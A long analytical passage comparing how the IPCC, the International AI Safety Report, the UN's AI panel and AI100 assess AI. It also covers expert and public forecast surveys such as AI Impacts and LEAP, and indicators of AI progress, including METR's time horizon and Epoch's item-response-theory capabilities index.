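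Because the methods stay the same, a reader can attribute most differences to the climate and not to a new group of authors. The sixth assessment put human-caused warming at 1.07°C on average for 2010 to 2019. The Indicators paper of June 2025 put it at 1.22°C for 2015 to 2024. The carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C fell from 500 billion tonnes at the start of 2020 to 130 billion at the start of 2025. Emissions of roughly 40 billion tonnes a year explain a little over half of that drop. Most of the rest came from better estimates, for instance of how other pollutants affect the temperature. Even in a series with stable methods, then, changes can reflect better measurement as well as changes in the world.

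These papers go through journal peer review but not government approval. They can be quick because the IPCC has already done the slow work of settling what to measure and how.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 commissioned the first assessment of this kind for AI, the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report, which covers general-purpose AI (systems that can do many different tasks). The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, and 29 nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated someone to its advisory panel, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

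Unlike in the IPCC's process, the experts who wrote the International AI Safety Report had full discretion over its content, so government nominees could advise but not delete. The report keeps the IPCC's restraint about policy. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) explains that it makes no specific policy recommendations. Its audience still includes decision-makers, and PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced it as an input to the AI summit that India hosted later that month.

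Writing on the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Later that month, before it was published, OpenAI announced its o3 model's jump on the FrontierMath benchmark, and Bengio had to add a note from the chair to cover it. By the autumn of 2025 the team had concluded that a yearly report was too slow. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduced the first Key Update, a much shorter document on what had changed, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) followed in late November with a second, on technical safeguards and risk management, in *International AI Safety Report 2025*.

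The editions describe uncertainty in prose, noting where the evidence is thin and where experts disagree, and have no counterpart to the IPCC's likelihood table. The 2026 edition treats it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or speed up dramatically. No outcome could contradict this, though it may well be an honest account of what the experts think. If the edition had defined each possibility and given it a probability, a reader in 2030 could see how likely the experts had thought the actual outcome was.

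The IPCC's grid would also be useful for findings that rest mainly on one organisation's measurements, such as METR's time horizons. Under the IPCC's guidance, a report could not label such a finding as supported by several independent lines of evidence. Readers would see from the label that the finding lacked this support, without looking up the references.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in 2025 through resolution 79/325, according to the UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. The panel has 40 members. They come from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist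 who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Secretary-General António Guterres introduced them at the launch of the panel's first report, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026).

The mandate of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI borrows the IPCC's language. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the panel's work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive" and its task as documenting both consensus and disagreement. The panel can also issue thematic briefs during the year. Governments appointed its members on the Secretary-General's recommendation, but the members write the report themselves, and governments do not review it line by line.

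In a press release, the United Nations (2026) describes the report as part of an effort "to build a shared understanding of AI" and promises a first comprehensive report in 2027. UN News (2026) quotes Guterres as saying, "We can no longer say we did not know," which points to what publicity adds. Private briefings could have given each government the same facts, but each could then have kept pretending to the others that it didn't know them.

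He also told governments not to wait, which is a prescription. The panel can stay neutral because someone else at the same launch draws the political conclusion, though listeners may not distinguish that conclusion from the panel's findings. The panel's own headline warning, that today's safeguards cannot keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities, is hard to check because it specifies no date and no measure of either safeguards or capabilities. Two readers in 2028 could disagree about whether it came true.

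### AI100

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, is older than either and involves no governments. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist, took part in a discussion of AI's long-term future in 2008 and 2009 that raised more questions than one study could answer. He proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford University accepted in 2014, according to AI100's own history. A standing committee chooses the questions and recruits a new panel every five years to answer them.

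The third AI100 report came out on 10 November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, describes a panel of 12 chaired by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The panel answered twelve standing questions and compared its answers with those of 2021. The 2021 panel reported that Horvitz wanted the questions repeated because it takes at least two points to define a line. As with repeated surveys, the comparison is weaker if different people answer each time.

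AI100 comes closest of the three to checking its own past expectations. According to Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Wooldridge, the new report revisits the 2021 panel's predictions and examines why people in the field underestimated how far scaling (building AI with ever more data and computing power) would go. The new panel concludes that few people predicted where AI would be today, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

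That last sentence can't be graded as a forecast, because nobody recorded how large the surprise of the past five years was. The panel also expects the next phase of progress to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. This is more specific, so the panel of 2031 will be able to assess it at least partly. It could assess it more fully if the 2026 panel had given a number, such as an estimate of the computing power used to train the best model of 2031.

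| | Who writes | Who approves the text | How it expresses uncertainty | What a later reader could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Volunteer scientists | Governments, line by line for the summary | Scales for confidence and likelihood | Numerical projections for stated emissions |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 experts | The experts, with advice from government nominees | Prose, with notes on gaps and disagreements | Broad possibilities for 2030 |
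| UN panel | 40 experts | The panel | A record of consensus and disagreement | A warning with no date or measure |
| AI100 | A study panel of 12 | The panel | Prose | General expectations, which the next panel reviews |

### One body or two

The UN panel and the Safety Report overlap, as some researchers wanted. In August 2024, before either had published a full report, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative released *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*. In it, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued that no single institution could give the world a shared understanding of AI's risks, because speed and political legitimacy call for different procedures.

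Under one proposal, the UN would run a process much like the IPCC's, with deep government involvement, a cycle of several years, and reports on a wide range of AI issues, including those that matter most to poorer countries. A separate group of independent scientists would publish every year on the risks of the most advanced systems. The two would share some advisers or staff and attend each other's meetings, but otherwise stay apart so that diplomacy didn't slow the scientists down and a small group of specialists didn't come to dominate the UN's process.

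The current arrangement resembles the proposal only in outline. There are two bodies, and Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, which links them more closely than shared staff would. But the UN panel took a few months over its first report and plans the next for the following year, and governments don't approve its text. It is therefore faster than the body Pouget and colleagues had in mind, but has less of the political backing that was supposed to justify the slower pace. Sharing a leader should help the two bodies avoid contradicting each other by accident, but it also makes their agreement somewhat weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be.

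### Whether the model suits a field that changes in months

In October 2023 the technology executives Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt called in the *Financial Times* for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They wanted governments to have an impartial account of what AI can do before trying to regulate it.

The obvious objection to using the IPCC's process for AI is that it is too slow. Its three eight-week rounds of comments take about five and a half months in total. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they almost triple during the review and grow about tenfold in a year. By comparison, human-caused warming increases by about 0.03°C a year. The AI100 panel acknowledged the problem, telling readers, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it."

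This is a good argument against describing the best current models in a slow report, but a weaker one against slow reports in general, because much of what governments need to know about AI goes out of date less quickly. Examples are how a test can mislead, which safeguards have failed and why, and what evidence would show that a system is dangerous. The IPCC already has a similar division, with long assessments to explain the science and the Indicators papers to provide the numbers. The Safety Report's Key Updates play a similar part to the Indicators papers, but their coverage is chosen afresh each time, while the Indicators papers mostly repeat a list. Several AI dashboards repeat their measurements, but no assessment body has settled which of them to use and by what method.

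The IPCC also has a shorter review process for its Technical Papers, which need only two rounds of comments of at least four weeks each. These papers can be reviewed quickly because they add no new science, whereas an update on AI has to include new results.

Access to evidence is another difficulty. IPCC authors draw mainly on peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers must be able to request any unpublished material they use. Much of the best evidence about AI belongs to companies that choose what to release. An assessment body could agree to look at confidential test results, but readers would then have to trust conclusions they can't trace.

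Line-by-line approval would probably be the hardest part to copy. Smith lists among the AI100 panel's conclusions that governments increasingly treat AI as a national security matter, with little agreement between them. Delegates from rival powers might spend a week removing every sentence that embarrassed one of their industries. But if the United States and China both approved a sentence, each would learn something about the other that it couldn't learn from an independent report. Climate delegates have managed line-by-line approval despite large conflicts of interest, but they had decades of practice and a science that wasn't changing while they talked. A reasonable compromise would be to ask governments to approve a page or two of findings that change slowly and leave the rest to the experts.

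None of these procedures would make AI assessments easier to grade. Hausfather and colleagues could test projections from 1970 because the projections came with numbers, dates and assumptions. An AI panel could also publish testable forecasts, even if its members disagreed. Each member could record a density forecast for a few indicators before the group's discussion, and the panel could print the forecasts in an annex. For now, anyone who wants to know whether AI is moving faster than expected has to look for the expectations in surveys, forecasting contests and markets.

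## What experts, forecasters and the public expect of AI

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has run the longest series of surveys on when machines will match people. It got answers from 352 AI researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The questions have stayed nearly the same, but each round starts from a new mailing list, so the series can't show whether individual researchers changed their minds.

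### Asking thousands of researchers

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at one of six leading AI venues, up from two venues in 2022. This came to about 20,000 people. According to its methods *FAQ*, AI Impacts tried to get replies from more than just enthusiasts by paying respondents about $50 each and sending many reminders. It also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about AI's dangers would have no special reason to take part. About 15% replied, and nearly everyone who started the survey finished it. Each person saw a random selection of the questions.

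A 15% response rate is normal for such a large mailing, and a more recent survey of AI researchers got only 4%, but the results could still be biased. For example, if researchers who expect fast progress are twice as likely to reply as everyone else and make up half the respondents, they make up only a third of the people invited. Two thirds of the field would then give a later date than the published median.

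AI Impacts looked for bias by collecting details about people who hadn't replied. Women had replied at about two thirds of the usual rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84% of it. Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected human-level AI earlier than others did, so having too few of them would make the survey's dates slightly too late. AI Impacts also checked whether alarmed researchers had pushed up its best-known result, a median chance of at least 5% that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. The median was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that alarmed researchers didn't inflate the extinction figure, but it is less useful for checking the dates, because a researcher can be eager to predict fast progress without ever having worried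 about extinction.

### Tasks and occupations

The survey has two questions about human-level AI. One is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is when it will be possible to build machines that carry out any occupation better and more cheaply. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined 2023 forecast gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. In the 2022 survey, the corresponding years were 2060 and 2164.

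An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task ought to be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Even if a job involves more than its tasks, such as taking responsibility when something goes wrong, that could hardly account for a gap of 69 years, especially as the question is about what machines could do and not about whether anyone would hire them. The gap isn't a fluke of one round, since AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) mentions that the occupation question had already drawn "strikingly later estimates" in 2016.

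The survey also varies the answer format. Half of respondents give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened, and the other half give the chance that it happens within a set number of years. The medians below are from *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which uses the raw answers from 2023.

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
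|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

Asking for a probability makes human-level AI seem further off than asking for a date. Someone who sees an even chance of an event within 20 years should answer 50% when asked how likely it is by then, but for "every task" the median answer was 30%. Each respondent received one version of the question at random, so the two groups should have held similar views.

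AI Impacts gets one date from thousands of answers by fitting a curve to each person's three figures and averaging the curves. The result also depends on the type of average used. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 1%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 90%. Their mean is about 20% and their median is 2%. According to Adamczewski, opinion on occupations is this lopsided for the middle of the century, and for 2080 and 2100 it splits into one cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average of 50% for either year would describe almost nobody's view.

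Adamczewski prefers to merge the "tasks" and "occupations" questions and take medians, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but is sure that any summary should also show how far the researchers disagree. The middle half of their estimates for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. He also found that people quote the "tasks" date far more often than the "occupations" date, so readers may come to share a belief about what AI researchers expect based on only the "tasks" question.

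The answer format can make a much bigger difference for small probabilities. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, people who answered in percent gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. AI Impacts replies that it knows of no other study with this result, and that researchers who have thought hard about the subject give figures at least as high as those who haven't.

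The 2024 round came out in 2026, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up its findings as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The delay makes the answers a poor guide to what researchers expect now, though they still record what researchers expected in 2024.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP surveys far fewer people, but does so much more often. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched it publicly in November 2025, the panel had 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The institute plans to survey the panel roughly every month for three years. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), it aims to map the full range of views among experts and the public, and to learn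 why people hold them.

Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and they produced 1.7 million words in the first three waves. These explanations can show disagreements that aren't visible in the numbers. In the ninth wave, the institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first block the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. Forecasters who expected it early took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Others thought that such restraint by companies would give governments less need to act.

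Optimism and pessimism alone don't explain the differences between the three groups' median answers. The first two rows below come from the 2025 waves. The next two come from the eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in spring 2026. The last comes from the ninth wave, which the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
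|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs in 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year by which AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Share who expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | 62% | 70% | 35% |

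The fourth row shows a share of each group, not a median. Superforecasters were the most likely to expect AI to be good for the country, and they also gave the highest chance of a serious accident or attack. These views are compatible because a technology can do much good and still cause one disaster in 25 years. The public expected less from AI than experts did in 71% of the comparisons from the first three waves, and more in 21%.

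Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave much the same forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance alone. But with only 76 people in a group, a difference smaller than about a third of the usual spread between individuals would probably go undetected. A person's profession therefore seems to predict little of their forecast, though small differences between professions may exist.

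People within every profession disagree widely. A quarter of the experts thought that AI-discovered drugs would account for at least half of new drug sales in 2040, and another quarter thought 10% or less. Individual forecasters are also very unsure, for example about artificial general intelligence. LEAP defines this as a commercial system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it will happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

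Experts see an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. They put the chance of that at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 62.5%, which is about halfway between the 2050 and 2065 figures, so around 2057. This estimate is rough because it multiplies medians from two questions. The 2050 date can't be compared directly with AI Impacts' 2047, which covers physical work as well and doesn't depend on a panel's agreement.

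### The same question nine months later

In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked its panelists how much AI will have affected society by 2040. They assigned probabilities to levels on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

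| Average expected level, people who answered both times | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their expectations about twice as much as experts did, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's expectations hardly changed, so their distance from the experts' grew from 0.68 to 0.81. If the purpose is shared awareness, the public result is more worrying, because expectations changed mainly among people who follow AI closely.

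Individual forecasts also changed more than the averages suggest. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. These large revisions mostly cancelled out, so the average rose only slightly. Some of them may be noise, since people don't remember exactly how they answered nine months earlier. The institute could measure this noise by asking some panelists the same question twice within a few weeks.

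The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level grew from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century."

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In recent LEAP waves, participants forecast what the world will be like if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Expected US losses from cybercrime in 2031 were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress.

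The tenth wave ran from 16 June to 7 July and covered AI's benefits. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The median expert also expected US life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. Yet forecasters expected people around the world to rate their own lives about as highly as they do today, however fast AI progresses.

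The institute describes the rise from 2% to 10% as a fivefold increase in risk from moving to the world of rapid progress, and says the comparison partly identifies the extra risk. A world where AI has advanced rapidly by 2030 may also be one where governments chose not to regulate it, and the experts' 10% would include the effect of that choice. Slowing AI down therefore wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by four fifths.

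### A question about the panel's own opinion

LEAP's first wave introduced slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cancer cures by itself. LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. The average expert answered 28% for slow and 23% for rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

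The institute at first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post updated several times in November and December 2025. The first complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress and that, with no option for stagnation, panelists might have taken it as the least that could happen. One of the report's authors replied that people who expected less could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. METR's latest 50% time horizons are well above eight hours, so the programming part of that scenario no longer looks ambitious. The critic is still right that a lower option was missing, and this matters more now that later waves use "slow" as their baseline.

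The second complaint was that the share of panelists expected to call progress rapid is not the probability of rapid progress. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so rapid that every panelist calls it rapid, and that otherwise none will. Dev is certain that progress will be moderate, but thinks 23% of panelists will call it rapid anyway. Both expect an average share of 23%, though Dev sees no chance of rapid progress. Carla might also answer zero, the share she thinks most likely, because the question didn't make clear whether to give the average or the most likely share.

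More generally, suppose 70% of panelists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and 15% would choose it if it weren't. A forecaster who puts the chance of rapid progress at π should then answer

0.70π + 0.15(1 − π) = 0.15 + 0.55π.

An answer of 23% implies that π is about 15%. Anyone who accepts these assumptions must answer between 15% and 70%, however sure they are. Disagreement within the future panel pulls everyone's answers towards the middle, so two people with opposite views of AI seem to disagree less than they do.

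The institute's author defended the original presentation, arguing that nobody can measure "the general level of AI progress", so some other rule has to settle the question, and a rule based on the panel's later vote at least makes it possible to reward accurate answers. By 2 December 2025, the institute had changed the report, which now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the rapid scenario fits best. It made the same correction to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum.

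LEAP's question on artificial general intelligence shows an easy way around the problem. It asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, which either happens or doesn't, so the answer is a true probability. However, it is still a forecast of the panel's opinion. Members who have lived with capable AI for five years may set a higher bar than they would have in 2025, and people who leave the panel won't vote. A written definition limits the change in members' standards, as long as nobody rewrites it.

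The scenario question accidentally produced useful data on how panelists expect one another's opinions to change. If LEAP also collected each panelist's own probability for each scenario, readers could see whether experts misjudge one another as the husbands in Riyadh did.

*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by the forecasting firm Good Judgment, makes one other public complaint about LEAP's summaries. It objects that the institute's blog post on the fifth wave made superforecasters sound more confident that AI would soon beat them at forecasting than the full report did. Good Judgment has a stake in this question because it promotes human superforecasters working together with AI. The complaint still matters because the wording of the summary largely determines what the public learns. More people will read a blog post than a report with a hundred pages of appendices.

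### What economists add

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago surveyed economists. The researchers asked separately how capable AI will become and how those capabilities would affect growth, productivity, employment and inequality. They also asked for forecasts assuming rapid progress. They checked each person's answers for consistency, and reweighted the economists' answers to see whether the make-up of the sample had affected the results.

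Forecasting AI progress separately from its economic effects can reveal disagreements that a single growth forecast hides. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.6% a year. The first sees a 10% chance of rapid AI progress, which would bring 8% growth, and expects 2% otherwise. The second sees a 60% chance of rapid progress but thinks it would raise growth only from 2% to 3%. If rapid progress then arrives, the first will expect 8% growth and the second 3%, and a government that had relied on their apparent agreement would have two conflicting forecasts.

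LEAP asked its panel a similar question in its tenth wave. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expected them to grow by 5% in 2050, with a one in ten chance of at least 10%. The experts expected much less change in developing countries, where growth would stay close to 6%. Some argued that AI would close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs to better ones.

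*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares Anthropic's staff with American adults to find the source of such disagreements. More than half the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while 5% of US workers thought so about their own jobs. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. This suggests that the two groups differ mainly over how capable AI will be. In METR's pilot study, by contrast, experts and superforecasters still disagreed about disasters after assuming the same acceleration. People may share a rough view of how automation affects jobs but not of how acceleration affects the risk of catastrophe.

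### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

The surveys differ in whom they count as an expert. AI Impacts counts anyone who has published at a major venue, LEAP's organisers pick people with strong credentials in several fields, and superforecasters qualify by their record on mostly geopolitical questions. People who build AI know more about the technology, but have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or law firms will adopt it. They may also have chosen the field because they believed in it, a bias that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. AI Impacts concedes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, but argues that governments have to act on someone's predictions, and that it was useful to learn that many researchers take the danger seriously, because people had assumed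 they didn't.

Working at an AI company gives a person both better information and a reason to exaggerate. In Sacher and colleagues' survey, which Anthropic ran, 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The staff may know more about unreleased models, but their company's value depends on rapid progress. The problem is small in LEAP because only 20 of the 339 experts at launch worked for one of five leading AI companies. Even if all 20 had given the highest answers, removing them would only move the median to what is now the 47th percentile.

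Publicly committing to a position can bias people even when they have no money at stake. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They belong to the group that published *AI 2027*, so they have returned to the date in that title. But they had moved away from it, and as late as August the member who expected the fastest progress gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Revising in both directions as evidence comes in makes forecasters more deserving of trust than never revising at all.

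Panels also suffer from attrition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in LEAP's second wave. The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the impact question both times are about two thirds of the number on the panel at launch, though some of the others may only have skipped a wave. The missing experts could have cancelled the average rise of 0.2 levels among those who stayed, but if they are a third of the experts, they would have had to lower their forecasts by an average of 0.4 levels, twice as large a change.

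Opinion polls reach more typical members of the public than LEAP does, because LEAP's public group consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier studies. But the polls mostly don't collect forecasts. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which 55% to 77% of adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each poll was worded differently, which may explain much of the range. These figures can't substitute for forecasts, because a person can think AI is moving too fast while expecting it to achieve very little.

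Since September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute has also been collecting forecasts from AI models. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the institute's dashboard, on which several leading models estimate the chance of catastrophes and update their estimates almost in real time. Models can answer the same question every day, while human forecasters may get bored or drop out. But the companies that make the models also make the products that might cause the catastrophe, and the models' training data may include the experts' published forecasts. If the models agree with the experts, they may just be repeating what the experts wrote.

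## Indicators and dashboards of AI progress

Nobody can check a forecast, whether from an expert or an AI model, until someone has measured what happened. People discussing the speed of AI progress also need to look at the same measurements, as the opposite verdicts on *AI 2027* showed.

A useful indicator for shared awareness measures something people care about, stays comparable over years, has room to rise, is available soon after the period it covers, and is hard to game. These requirements conflict. A test that never changes gives comparable scores, but models eventually solve nearly all of it, and developers have years to train for it. A harder replacement leaves room for improvement, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. Developers can't easily train for a secret test, but outsiders can't check it. The things people care about most, such as jobs and health, change slowly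 and for many reasons besides AI.

### Five series that people use

Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly report that collects figures on research, benchmark scores, investment, laws and public opinion, many of them from other organisations. It covers much of what people care about but has no single value to follow. It is also slow, so the 2026 edition, published in the spring, mostly describes 2025. Like other slow reports, it is a better guide to investment and laws than to the abilities of the latest models.

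Epoch AI adds new models to its Capabilities Index throughout the year, and the highest score so far is about 174. It also publishes the benchmark scores behind the index so that others can repeat the calculation. Its other data pages cover quantities such as the computing power developers use. The main weakness of the index is that it has no unit.

METR's time horizon is easier to explain because it is in hours of human work. But Kinniment and colleagues, who reported that the horizon is now as much as 27 hours, warned that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. METR would need 3,200 hours of skilled work to time two people on each of fifty 32-hour tasks, and at the current pace the best models would double their horizon again in less than four months.

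The growth of the time horizon is better established than its level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, who finish quickly. METR would then have rated those tasks as shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

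The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The institute found that models could complete about half of a set of apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from around a tenth in early 2024. Hacking ability concerns governments more directly than mathematics scores do. The institute keeps many of its tests confidential because a published test could help attackers or end up in a model's training data. Confidentiality makes the results harder to game, but it also means readers have to trust them.

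Company revenue is the only one of the five series that depends on people paying for AI. Companies often report it as an annualised figure, the latest month multiplied by twelve, so a company that took in $1 billion in December reports $12 billion even if it earned only $6 billion that year. The $30.4 billion that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached at the end of 2025 is annualised in this way. Revenue has no ceiling, but it reflects price and marketing as well as the AI's ability. If a company halves its prices and usage doubles, its revenue stays the same.

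The table gives a rough grade for each series.

| Series | Latest value | Measures what people care about | Comparable over years | Room to rise | Prompt | Hard to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index 2026 | No single value | Yes | Varies | Varies | No | Varies |
| Epoch's index | About 174 (November 2026) | Indirectly | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| METR's time horizon | Up to 27 hours (November 2026) | Partly | Partly, as the tasks have changed | Only with new tasks | Mostly | Partly |
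| UK institute's hacking tests | About 50% at apprentice level (December 2025) | Yes | Mostly | Only on harder levels | No | Mostly |
| Revenue of three companies | $30.4 billion a year (end of 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly |

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A composite index solves the problem of benchmarks filling up by linking old tests to new ones through the models that took both. The method comes from exam research, where it has the name item response theory. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for an index that combines several mathematics tests. A model's chance of answering a question correctly is

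1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones. The same curve can describe a model's score on a whole benchmark.

Suppose an easy benchmark and a hard one both have a = 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, and nobody has tested it on the hard one. Model B scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. Model C scores 98% and 73%.

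The scale starts with the easy benchmark, whose difficulty is set at 0. A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so A's ability is also 0. B's 88% on the easy benchmark corresponds to an ability of 2. B's 27% on the hard benchmark puts its ability one unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. C's 73% on the hard benchmark puts its ability one unit above 3, at 4. B therefore improved on A by 2 units, and C improved on B by the same amount. Progress appears to slow if only the easy benchmark is used, because B gained 38 percentage points over A there and C gained only 10 over B. The common scale also makes A and C comparable, although A was never tested on the hard benchmark.

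A computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values whose predicted scores are closest to the real ones. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so the data don't determine where zero is. They don't determine the size of a unit either. Epoch AI sets both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. If A had 130 points and C had 150, B would have 140.

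The link between two tests can be weak if few models have taken both, which makes the index less reliable. If B had scored 38% on the hard benchmark instead of 27%, that benchmark's estimated difficulty would be 2.5 and C's estimated ability would be 3.5, even though C's own scores were the same. New results can also change earlier index scores.

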